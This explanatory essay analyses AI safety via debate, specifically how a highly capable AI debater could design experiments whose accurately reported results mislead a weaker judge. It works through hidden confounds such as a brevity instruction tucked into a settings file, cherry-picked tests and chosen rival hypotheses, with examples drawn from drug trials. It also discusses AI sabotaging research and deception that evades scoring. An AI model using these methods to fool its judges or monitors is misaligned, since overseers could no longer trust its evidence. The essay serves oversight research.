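# Misleading experiments proposed by a superhuman AI debater

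## Debates that are settled by running an experiment

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who rely on them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI system, decides which one won. Argument alone cannot settle some questions, such as whether a drug works or whether software behaves as its makers intend. One debater may then propose an experiment. The judge, or someone the judge trusts, runs it, and the judge decides the debate by the result. A debater far more capable than the judge could design the experiment so that its result looks decisive when it is not, even if the experiment is run exactly as planned and reported accurately.

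### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's falsehoods. Training rewards the winner. This is similar to self-play, in which a program competes against copies of itself, a method that has produced strong chess and Go players.

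In one illustration, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a point that may not have occurred to the judge, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are strong, it is evidence about the rest, because a debater with a better reply would have used it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

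Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a debater does best by giving the true answer and defending it well. Both debaters may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and later evidence supports them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Debate helped the human judges correct themselves, but when weaker language models were the judges, its effect ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

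### Why facts about the world are a special case

A debate has to end in a claim the judge can check. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, but can ask the debater how many are below half a million, and subtraction then gives the claimed count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and the other debater says which. Repeating this step on the disputed half narrows the dispute to a single number after about twenty steps, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues use this example to support the more general result that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

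Unlike the judge of the prime-counting debate, the judge of a dispute about the world needs outside information. Irving and colleagues modelled such disputes with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Each debater named a digit, one of them truthfully, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit beforehand.

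The debaters in that game could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. Irving and colleagues think debate cannot work without this condition. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads if the judge never sees the coin. So *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists "some checkable facts" among the requirements for a good test of debate.

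An experiment can supply a checkable fact when none is available. Debates may need experiments more often than the early theory suggested. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in having learned facts about the universe that people have not. If they are right, debates between very capable systems will often depend on claims that reasoning from shared premises cannot settle.

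Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a given training method makes an AI model less likely to deceive its users.

Developers may well want to use debate on questions like this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing its AI research is safe to use. The main worry is that the system sabotages the research, for example by producing false results, and the proposal is to train it through debate to be honest. One copy of the system would help the developers design research but could not run any code. Another would work for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, then send back something like a research paper. Both copies' output is, or depends on, a choice of experiments, and a bad choice could sabotage the research just as a false result could.

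Most studies of debate have had judges rely on something other than experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a group of earlier studies in which debaters draw evidence from a text that the judge cannot see. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters argue over factual claims about COVID-19, with reference sources to cite, before judges who hold strong prior views. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training on an AI judge's verdicts. Under its instructions to the judge, nobody may run code, search or use a calculator, and a mathematical solution counts as wrong if it cites an advanced result without proving it. Texts and reference sources exist before the debate starts, but the result of an experiment depends on what is compared, on which data and by what measure, and here one of the debaters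 makes those choices.

Theorists have usually not addressed this difference. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debaters and the judge can consult an oracle, a black box that answers any query in a single step. The oracle stands for human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or camera and sensor readings. The paper does not treat what a reading is evidence for as a separate problem.

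*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also treats human judgement as an oracle. In its main example, an AI agent has written a social-science paper, and one of its claims rests on what most published studies found. The agent says that two-thirds of the studies are sound and support the claim. If in truth no more than half do, the agent has misreported at least one-sixth of all the studies. An opposing debater who picks at random from the two-thirds the agent cited will therefore pick a misreported study at least a quarter of the time (one-sixth divided by two-thirds). The debate then moves to that study, and from there to smaller claims, until a person can judge one directly. This is an efficient way to find a flaw, but it leads to the question of whether a piece of empirical research is sound, and the theory relies on a person correctly judging some smaller claim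 on which the answer depends.

### The debate game with an experiment

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give experiments an explicit place. Their debate game runs as follows.

1. Chance picks a world w, a complete description of how things are, from a set W of possible worlds according to a prior probability distribution π. Both debaters see w and the question.
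2. The debaters choose their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
3. They make arguments in turn until the dialogue ends. The full record of question, answers and arguments is t.
4. A rule E, which the designer of the debate has laid down, picks one experiment on the basis of the dialogue, e = E(t). The experiment has the result e(w).
5. The first debater receives a payoff u₁(t, e(w)) between −1 and 1, and the second receives the negative of it.
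6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate. A tie goes to either at random.
7. The distance between that outcome and the true answer is the debate error.

The payoffs depend only on the dialogue and the experiment's result, e(w), where w is the true world. A false answer therefore earns as much as a true one if the dialogue and the result favour it equally. The choice of experiment depends on what the debaters have said, so each has a reason to steer it. Both can see w, so they know how every possible experiment would come out before it is run. Kovařík and Carey mention a variant in which the debaters see only part of the world. This is closer to real research, but a debater who knows much more than the judge could still often predict the result.

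In the formal definition, an experiment is a function e: W → 2^W, where 2^W is the collection of all subsets of W. The result e(w) is a set of worlds rather than a measurement such as a percentage, and by running the experiment the judge learns that the true world belongs to that set. For instance, a judge who weighs a parcel and reads two kilograms is left with all the worlds in which the parcel weighs two kilograms. In feature debate, the simplified version that Kovařík and Carey analyse in detail, each experiment reveals the value of one elementary feature of the world. The definition also covers random variation, because W can be any set, so a world can include how the experiment's chance events turn out.

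Kovařík and Carey describe experiments as a cheaper and "possibly less reliable" way of obtaining information. Under their definition, an experiment can be unreliable only by being uninformative. A poor experiment leaves a large set of worlds possible, so the judge learns little. But the judge knows which set it is, and the set always contains the true world, so a judge who reasons correctly from the result never excludes the truth.

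A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much that assumption carries. Suppose that there are three possibilities for the training method:

- It makes the model less deceptive, and a test finds fewer deceptive answers (prior probability 0.3).
- The model deceives as often as before but in ways that the test misses, so the test again finds fewer (0.3).
- Nothing changes, and the test finds as many as before (0.4).

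The test finds fewer deceptive answers. This result rules out the third possibility and leaves the other two, so e(w) contains both. The probability that the method works rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. A judge who has never thought of the second possibility believes that only the first is left and becomes certain that the method works. If the second is true, the judge has ruled it out based on an accurate report of the result.

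The judge in the formal game cannot misinterpret the result of an experiment, because e(w) arrives already interpreted. A human judge receives a number and a description of what somebody did, and has to work out which worlds are compatible with them. The problem of misleading experiments arises when a debater deliberately causes the judge to get this step wrong.

These mistakes also affect training, because the verdicts serve as training signals. Lechner and colleagues study a learner that sees only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. They prove that for some problems where a learner with a flawless judge would make at most d mistakes, k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels and a few of them are wrong, its error rate eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels. When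 it learns from debates, its error rate may stay above the rate of wrong verdicts, so a small share of misjudged debates can do lasting damage.

### Proposal, objection, run and reading

The dialogue and the experiment in Kovařík and Carey's game translate into four steps, always in the same order. In the first step, the proposal, one debater (the proposer) puts forward an experiment to support its answer. Before the run, the proposer must fix the design, which consists of the conditions to compare, the data, the procedure, the measure, the analysis and the rule for reading the result. In the dispute about deception, the proposer might suggest asking the model the same thousand questions before and after training, counting the deceptive answers with a stated scoring method, and taking a drop of at least one-fifth as support for its side.

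The other debater, the opponent, can then accept the design or argue that it has a flaw, for example that the scoring method overlooks a common kind of deception. The judge considers both sides and decides whether the experiment should go ahead as proposed. As in the formal game, all this happens before there is a result, although both debaters may be able to predict it well.

The trusted runner then carries out the experiment as designed and reports what happened. The runner may be the judge, or a person or AI system that the judge relies on. Finally, the judge applies the agreed rule to the result, draws a conclusion about the disputed claim and decides the debate.

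The runner is assumed to be honest and competent, so any deception must be in the experiment's design. The runner does not invent data, drop inconvenient cases or depart from the procedure. Real experiments do go wrong in these ways, but a judge who suspects this can have someone else repeat the experiment and compare the results. Repetition would not expose a flaw in the design, because a second honest runner who follows the same instructions should get much the same result.

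An honest runner also meets Irving and colleagues' condition for debate, that whatever the debaters reveal to the judge cannot be a lie. Their own experiment suggests that this is not enough. The liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games, even though every pixel it showed was genuine. Its wins were concentrated on two digits, because a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels in the pen stroke. An honest debater therefore could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

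## What makes an experiment misleading when its result is reported truthfully

The liar in the digit game won by showing genuine pixels to which the judge gave too much weight. A debater can likewise win with a truthfully reported experiment if the judge gives the result too much weight. We can measure the judge's error using the likelihood ratio.

### Measuring how far a design misleads

The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A result with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and supports neither side. To take account of a result, the judge multiplies the prior odds of the claim by the ratio. (Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7.)

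Let L be the true ratio of a result, meaning the ratio someone would assign if they knew no more about the disputed claim than the judge does but fully understood how the design works and how the proposer came to choose it. Let J be the ratio the judge assigns. A design is misleading to the extent that J exceeds L, as measured by J/L. There is no sharp point at which a design becomes misleading, but a small excess is normal in any research and does little harm.

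The dispute about whether a training method makes an AI model less deceptive can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the method works. As before, the result is positive if the model gives at least one-fifth fewer deceptive answers after training. If the method works, the probability of a positive result is 0.9. The judge believes that the false-alarm rate, the probability of a positive result if the method does not work, is 0.05, but it is actually 0.6.

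The judge could underestimate the false-alarm rate by thinking only of training methods that change nothing, for which the test comes out positive 5% of the time. These might be only 40% of the methods that do not work. The other 60% might push the model's deception into forms that the scoring overlooks, and the test would then come out positive 97% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate would be 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.6.

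After a positive result, the judge calculates a ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18 and a new probability of

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

The true ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the judge should have arrived at

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

The judge overstates the evidence by a factor of twelve. In an imagined set of 1,000 disputes of this kind, the method works in 300.

| | What the judge expects | What happens |
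|---|---|---|
| Positive results when the method works | 270 | 270 |
| Positive results when it does not | 35 | 420 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 89% | 39% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 18 | 1.5 |

A judge who followed the test in all 1,000 disputes would be right in 550, because it passes 270 working methods and fails 280 useless ones. A judge who ran no experiment and rejected every claim as improbable would be right in 700. The experiment therefore leaves the judge worse off than having no evidence, even though the trusted runner reports every count accurately.

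An overstatement of the same size can also be harmless. At a prior of 0.3, any likelihood ratio above 7/3 makes the claim more likely true than false. If the true ratio were 5 and the judge took it for 60, the judge would be far too confident but still right to favor the claim.

### Fakery, bad luck, weak tests and honest mistakes

In the running example, the result is correct, but the judge is wrong about the false-alarm rate, which nobody has measured and which does not appear in the runner's report. This differs from fabricating data, which falsifies the result itself.

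A sound design can give the wrong answer by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a test will support a false claim about once in twenty runs. The statistician Richard Royall called such results misleading evidence, but the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, points out that he meant accidents of sampling, not anything a researcher does to mislead. If one of two precise hypotheses stated beforehand is true, the probability of a likelihood ratio above c in favour of the false one is at most 1/c. Evidence that really had a ratio of 18 would therefore favour a false claim at most about once in eighteen times, whereas the proposer's test does so six times in ten.

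A weak experiment has a ratio near 1, and the judge knows it. The same test of the training method would be weak rather than misleading if the judge knew that its false-alarm rate was 0.6. A positive result would then correctly move the judge's probability from 0.3 to 0.39. Whether a design misleads therefore depends on what the judge knows as well as on the design, so an opponent can make a misleading experiment merely weak by explaining its flaw.

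Honest mistakes are harder to separate, because they can produce the same gap between J and L. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that a result right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a likelihood ratio of only about 3 to 1. Readers may wrongly infer odds of 19 to 1, a sixfold overstatement that nobody need have planned. The proposer's intention matters because it affects which mistakes a judge will face. A careless researcher's mistakes sometimes hurt their own case, and many are kinds that reviewers know to look for. A debater rewarded in training for winning will tend to make the choices that favour its answer and that this particular judge will overlook.

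Suppose the proposer hand-picks ten questions that the model answers honestly after training. The proposer could probably find ten such questions whether or not the method works, so the ratio is close to 1. The judge learns that the model can answer honestly, which may be worth knowing, but not how often it does. A judge who knows about the selection can allow for it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) has language models play a prosecutor and a judge, and one set of instructions warns the judge that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, although what it reveals is always true. Hand-picked questions make a design misleading when the proposer presents them as a fair sample.

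### A flawed design that gives the right answer

In 270 of the 1,000 imagined disputes, the test comes out positive and the method works. The judge reaches the correct conclusion, but the design is just as misleading as in the 420 disputes where it leads to a false one, because in all of them its ratio is 1.5 and the judge takes it to be 18.

The judge is right by luck, because the test would probably have come out positive even if the judge had been wrong. Philosophers who study knowledge have long worried about true beliefs like this. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner and a co-author connect this work to the statistics of testing by asking whether a test has ruled out the relevant alternatives, meaning the other possibilities that deserve to be taken seriously. The proposer's test has not ruled out that the deception has changed form.

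This matters for debate because an opponent who defends the wrong answer may still be right that the experiment is flawed, so a judge cannot evaluate the objection by asking which answer is correct. If the verdict is used for training, it also rewards the proposer for offering a test that would have favoured its answer whether or not that answer was correct.

### A sound design chosen to help its proposer

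Advocates often choose experiments for their own advantage without hiding anything. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a drug company that decides which animal tests to carry out first. Whether such a choice misleads anyone depends on what the audience understands. The standard analysis is *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

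The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict. Both think the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the outcome fully and honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and what the prosecutor wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely.

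With no investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. A perfect investigation leads the judge to convict only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains in terms of labels. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and an investigation labels some of the 100 "convict". If only the guilty get the label, it is always right. If ten innocent people get it too, three-quarters of the 40 people with the label are guilty, and the judge still convicts them all. The prosecutor can continue until 30 innocent people have the label. Half of the 60 are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

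Let q be the probability that the investigation points to guilt when the defendant is innocent, and suppose that it always does so when the defendant is guilty. After a report of guilt, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q). The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, so q can be at most 3/7. At q = 3/7, the judge convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor cannot improve on this, because every guilty defendant already receives a report of guilt, and any increase in q would lead the judge to acquit everyone.

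The investigation suits the prosecutor very well, but it is not misleading. A report of guilt has a likelihood ratio of 1/(3/7) = 7/3, and the judge assigns it that ratio. The judge is also no worse off, because 70 of 100 verdicts are correct (30 convictions of the guilty and 40 acquittals of the innocent), the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. The judge's beliefs are right on average too. The investigation leaves the probability of guilt at 0 for 40% of defendants and at 0.5 for 60%, which averages to the original 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5).

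The judge would be protected with other numbers too. A judge who knows how strongly a result supports a claim can always ignore it and decide as before, and so will follow it only when doing so is at least as good on average as ignoring it. In the dispute about deception, a judge who knew that the true ratio was 1.5 would reject the claim whatever the result, and would be right in 700 disputes out of 1,000 instead of 550.

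A proposer that hides how a test works can also win more disputes than any experiment would allow if the judge understood its design. With a prior of 0.3, that limit is 60% of disputes. The proposer wins 69% with the flawed test, because the test comes out positive that often. It would win 97% with a test whose false-alarm rate was 1 if the judge still believed the rate was 0.05.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument needs two conditions. One is that the prosecutor cannot alter or suppress the outcome. If the prosecutor could only talk, the judge in this example would ignore everything the prosecutor said and always acquit, according to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024). In a debate, using a trusted runner satisfies this condition.

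The runner cannot meet the other condition, that the judge understands how the information is produced. Kamenica (2019), a review of the field, includes this condition in its definition of the theory's subject. In the model, the judge sees the probability of each outcome for guilty and for innocent defendants, whereas the judge of a debate sees a procedure made up of a list of questions, a scoring method and a threshold. Even if the proposer publishes the whole procedure, the judge may still have no idea of the false-alarm rate.

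Some evidence suggests that real audiences lack this understanding. Kamenica and Gentzkow model a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's best choice in the model is usually either a study that reveals everything or no study at all, depending on how closely the lobbyist's interests match the public's. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if such studies are worth the money, the audience is probably not fully rational, or the lobbyist can distort the results afterwards, or the interests differ from those in their simple model. They add that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be the reason.

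### When the proposer can predict the result

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses an investigation knowing no more than the judge about whether the defendant is guilty. The debaters in Kovařík and Carey's game know how every possible experiment would turn out, so a proposer can mislead the judge with a soundly designed one.

Suppose the proposer can choose among twenty independent tests, each with a probability of 0.9 of supporting a true claim and 0.05 of supporting a false one. The proposer works out all twenty results privately and proposes a test that will come out positive. The probability that there is at least one such test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, if the claim is false, and almost 1 if it is true. A favourable result from this proposer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. A judge who studied the chosen test and found nothing wrong with it would still calculate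 the ratio as 0.9/0.05, or 18.

The judge can't detect this by examining the chosen test, because the fault lies in how the proposer selected it. To understand a design fully, the judge also has to know what else the proposer could have offered. In this example, asking for more tests would help, because a proposer with a false claim has three or more favourable tests only about 8% of the time, while one with a true claim nearly always does. Real tests of the same claim tend to share weaknesses, so asking for more would help less in practice.

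Statisticians have argued about a similar problem for decades. In an example from *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), someone turns over the top card of a shuffled pack and finds the ace of diamonds. This result would be certain if all 52 cards were aces of diamonds, but has probability 1/52 with a normal pack, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the trick pack is 52. But any other card would have supported a different trick pack just as strongly, so this reasoning would always give strong evidence against a normal pack. Royall accepted the ratio and thought people were uncomfortable with it because they confused evidence with belief. Mayo answers that a ratio cannot be judged apart from the procedure that led to it.

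### Severe tests

Mayo expresses this idea as a severity requirement. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. The probability in the second condition is the test's severity. In the dispute about deception, a positive result agrees with the claim. The judge thinks that a useless training method would have failed the test with probability 0.95, but the real figure is 0.4.

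The requirement applies to the whole procedure, including any search that came before the result. Mayo describes a researcher who finds no benefit in a drug trial, then searches the data by age, sex, employment and other characteristics until some group of treated patients does better than the untreated. The likelihood ratio for that group may be impressive, but the claim has not passed a severe test, because the researcher would probably have found some such group even if the drug did nothing. Mayo compares this to a marksman who draws a target around the bullet holes. A proposer who predicts twenty results and reveals one does the same kind of search before the experiment. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) states a weak form of the principle that covers both cases: agreement between data and a claim is no evidence for the claim if the test would probably have produced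 equally good agreement even if the claim were false.

Severity also shows how a judge can go wrong by comparing a claim with too few rivals. In an example Mayo takes from three of her critics, someone sees one white swan. The sighting refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it overwhelmingly supports the claim that 90% of swans are white over that hypothesis. But it does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% are white. A proposer can exploit this by inviting the judge to compare "the training worked" only with "nothing changed". The test has a severity of 0.03 against the possibility that the training only changed the form of the deception. The judge doesn't need to know how likely that possibility is to see that the test cannot exclude it.

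The same result can test some claims more severely than others. Mayo gives an example in which 100 measurements of water temperature have an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error (the typical error of such an average) of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150, the average would come out below 152 about 98% of the time, so the claim that the mean exceeds 150 passes a severe test. By the same calculation, the claim that it exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.84, and the claim that it exceeds 153 only 0.16. An experiment can therefore mislead even when every measurement is sound, if its rule for interpreting the result leads to too strong a claim. For example, a result may be good evidence that the deceptive answers the scoring recognises have become less common, but not that deception has.

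The main objection is that severity ignores base rates, meaning how common true claims of a given kind are. Spanos (2010), who disputes the objection, attributes it to the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein. Suppose only one training method in a thousand reduces deception, and the test is as good as the judge believes. Of 100,000 methods, 100 work, and 90 of those pass. Of the 99,900 that do not work, 4,995 pass. A method that passes has a less than 2% chance of working, even though it passed a test with a severity of 0.95. It seems odd to say that the data support a claim almost certain to be false.

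Mayo replies in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2013) with the example of Isaac, who does well on a test of college readiness but comes from a town where one student in a thousand is ready. That figure describes a student drawn at random from the town, and Mayo denies that it gives the probability that Isaac is ready. Her broader defence is that severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

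Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews the exchange and finds neither side's case decisive. In his view, Howson misunderstood classical statistics, and Achinstein's improved version rests on largely undefended assumptions about what people care about when they evaluate a hypothesis. He thinks Mayo's arguments are unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already favour the classical approach.

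The judge of a debate can use both quantities. Before the run, the judge must decide whether to accept the proposed experiment, and severity is the better guide because it does not require a prior probability, which the debaters could also dispute. After the run, the judge must choose an answer, and then the objection matters. A claim with a prior probability of one in a thousand should not win the debate even if it passes a sound test with a ratio of 18.

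## Hidden confounds and auxiliary assumptions

A proposer can design a misleading experiment by giving the result a second possible cause, which mostly helps support a false claim. It can also make the test depend on a false assumption, which mostly helps discredit a true claim.

### A second difference between the conditions

A comparison of two conditions should show what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. In the dispute about deception, only the training should change. Its effect is the difference between how often the model deceives after training and how often the same model would have deceived without the training, in otherwise identical circumstances. A confound is another difference between the conditions that can produce the result by itself. When there is a confound, a difference in the number of deceptive answers could come from the training, the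 confound, or both, and the totals don't show which.

Suppose the training method does nothing, but under the experiment's design only the treated model gets an instruction to answer briefly. Both models deceive in 24% of their long answers and 4% of their short ones, perhaps because a long answer has more room for a slanted statement. The instruction reduces the share of long answers from 80% to 10%. If each model answers 1,000 questions, the expected counts are as follows.

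| | Untreated model | Treated model, told to be brief |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 800 | 100 |
| Deceptive long answers | 192 (24%) | 24 (24%) |
| Short answers | 200 | 900 |
| Deceptive short answers | 8 (4%) | 36 (4%) |
| All deceptive answers | 200 (20%) | 60 (6%) |

Measured deception falls from 20% to 6%, a drop of 70%, while the agreed rule required a drop of one-fifth. The instruction would produce much the same drop alongside any useless method, so the false-alarm rate is close to 1 and the result is almost no evidence that the method works.

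Statistical significance and random assignment are usual marks of a careful experiment, but neither would protect the judge here. The 14-percentage-point gap is more than nine times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and more questions would make it even less plausible. Assigning questions to the two models at random would keep either from getting the easier ones, but it would not remove the instruction, which is part of the condition rather than the question.

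A judge who thought of length could compare long answers with long and short with short, and would see identical rates. Whoever runs the experiment could give the untreated model the instruction, and would also find 6%.

Sorting the answers by length is not always right. Suppose neither model receives an instruction, and the training itself makes the model brief. The runner would get the same table, but now the training really has cut the number of deceptive answers from 200 to 60. It did so by shortening the answers, so length is not a confound. Developers might still be disappointed, since they wanted a more honest model and got a terser one, but that is a dispute about what the claim means. Because the counts are the same in both cases, the judge has to know how each condition came about to tell them apart.

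A debater on the other side could use the same instruction to conceal a real effect. Suppose the method halves deception, to 12% of long answers and 2% of short ones, and the debater proposes telling only the untreated model to be brief. The untreated model then deceives in 6% of its answers. The treated model, which still gives long answers 80% of the time, deceives in 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%, so the method appears to increase deception by two-thirds.

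### How a confound stays hidden

The trusted runner follows the design, so the instruction to be brief must appear somewhere in it, though not necessarily in the description that the judge reads. The plan might say that each model runs with its standard settings, while the instruction is in the treated model's settings file. A patient judge or a fairly simple program could find it by comparing the two models' settings files line by line.

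Disclosing the full design would not necessarily solve the problem. The proposer could openly mention the instruction to keep answers short and give a sensible reason for it, such as that short answers cost less to score. A judge who does not know that this model deceives more in long answers may then see no reason to question the instruction. Once somebody asks whether length affects deception, counting the deceptive answers at different lengths would answer the question.

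The confound is harder to find when only someone with the proposer's knowledge could recognise it. Suppose the questions for the two models differ only in punctuation, and the proposer has learned from long study of this model that one style of punctuation makes it terse. To a person, the difference looks meaningless. Two conditions always differ in many ways, such as the time of day or the machine that runs them, so a judge who required identical conditions would never accept a design. The judge has to decide which differences could matter, and the proposer knows more about that. An opponent that knows the model equally well could point out the punctuation, but whether it would do so is an empirical question.

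The runner can prevent many such confounds by using the same files for both conditions and changing only the training. But the training itself can also contain a confound. If the examples used to teach honesty are all short, the model may learn brevity from them, and the experiment cannot show whether the same method would have worked with longer examples. The exact wording of the claim then matters, because "this training run reduced deceptive answers" may be true even if "teaching honesty this way reduces deceptive answers" is false.

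### Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Pharmaceutical companies often pay for trials that compare their own drug with a competitor's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) collected 42 reports of head-to-head trials of second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 manufacturer-sponsored trials, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and rated which drug came out ahead. They rated the sponsor's drug ahead in 27 of them (90%). The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed trials, so peer review made no visible difference.

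Company-funded trials comparing olanzapine, made by Eli Lilly, with risperidone, made by Janssen, usually favoured the sponsor's drug. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, olanzapine won all five trials that Lilly funded, and risperidone won three of the four that Janssen funded. A later systematic review, *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, found a similar pattern in a smaller group of trials. When industry-funded studies reported a difference between two of the newer drugs, it favoured the funder's product in five of six cases.

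A sponsor can improve its chances of a favorable result without reporting anything false, most clearly through the choice of dose. Evidence from the mid-1990s put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, with more movement-related side effects and no extra benefit above that. Heres and colleagues found that competitors' trials consistently used higher doses of risperidone than its manufacturer did, and several allowed up to 12 milligrams. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. Random assignment should make the two groups of patients in such a trial alike, but each drug still comes with its own dose, just as the treated model came with the instruction to be brief.

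Some evidence suggests that doses can decide which drug does better in a trial. In several of the trials that Heres and colleagues criticised, patients received on average less than 400 milligrams a day of clozapine, an older drug often used when others fail. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found clozapine superior to risperidone when the clozapine dose was above 400 milligrams a day.

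Doctors have to introduce some of these drugs gradually, so the drug that reaches its full dose sooner also has an advantage in a short trial. The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when several newer drugs were compared with it, so some volunteers may already have tried it without success. A trial that enrolled them would favour the newer drug, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

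A sponsor also chooses the competing drug and the outcome to measure. Heres and colleagues give the example of a company whose drug is known to cause little weight gain. If the company picks a competitor known to cause a lot and measures weight, it can predict the result before enrolling anyone. The rule for interpreting the result can also favor the sponsor's drug. Some trials aim to show only that a drug is about as good as its competitor, and two of them counted a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of the competitor's effect.

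Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative. They do not claim that these choices produced the sponsors' wins, and say that only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show that the feature mattered. They describe most of the problems as subtle and do not see them as evidence of an intention to mislead. Disputes about dose also arise in trials without a commercial sponsor. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that in CATIE, a large publicly funded comparison of antipsychotics, the typical dose of ziprasidone was 30% below the dose considered equivalent to that of olanzapine.

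One alternative explanation is that the sponsor's drug was sometimes better. The meta-analysis of 78 studies found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, so Lilly may have deserved its five wins. But that would not explain Janssen's three wins, or why a drug's results should depend on who paid for the trial.

Selective publication can make a drug look more effective than it is. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that its maker alone had funded, but in only one of three others. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective against the same competitor when its manufacturer was involved than when it was not. Differences in dose, trial length, enrolment and patient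 characteristics did not explain the gap. Adding unpublished trials removed most of it, which suggests that companies had published the trials that went well and withheld others. The gap was also smaller among preregistered trials.

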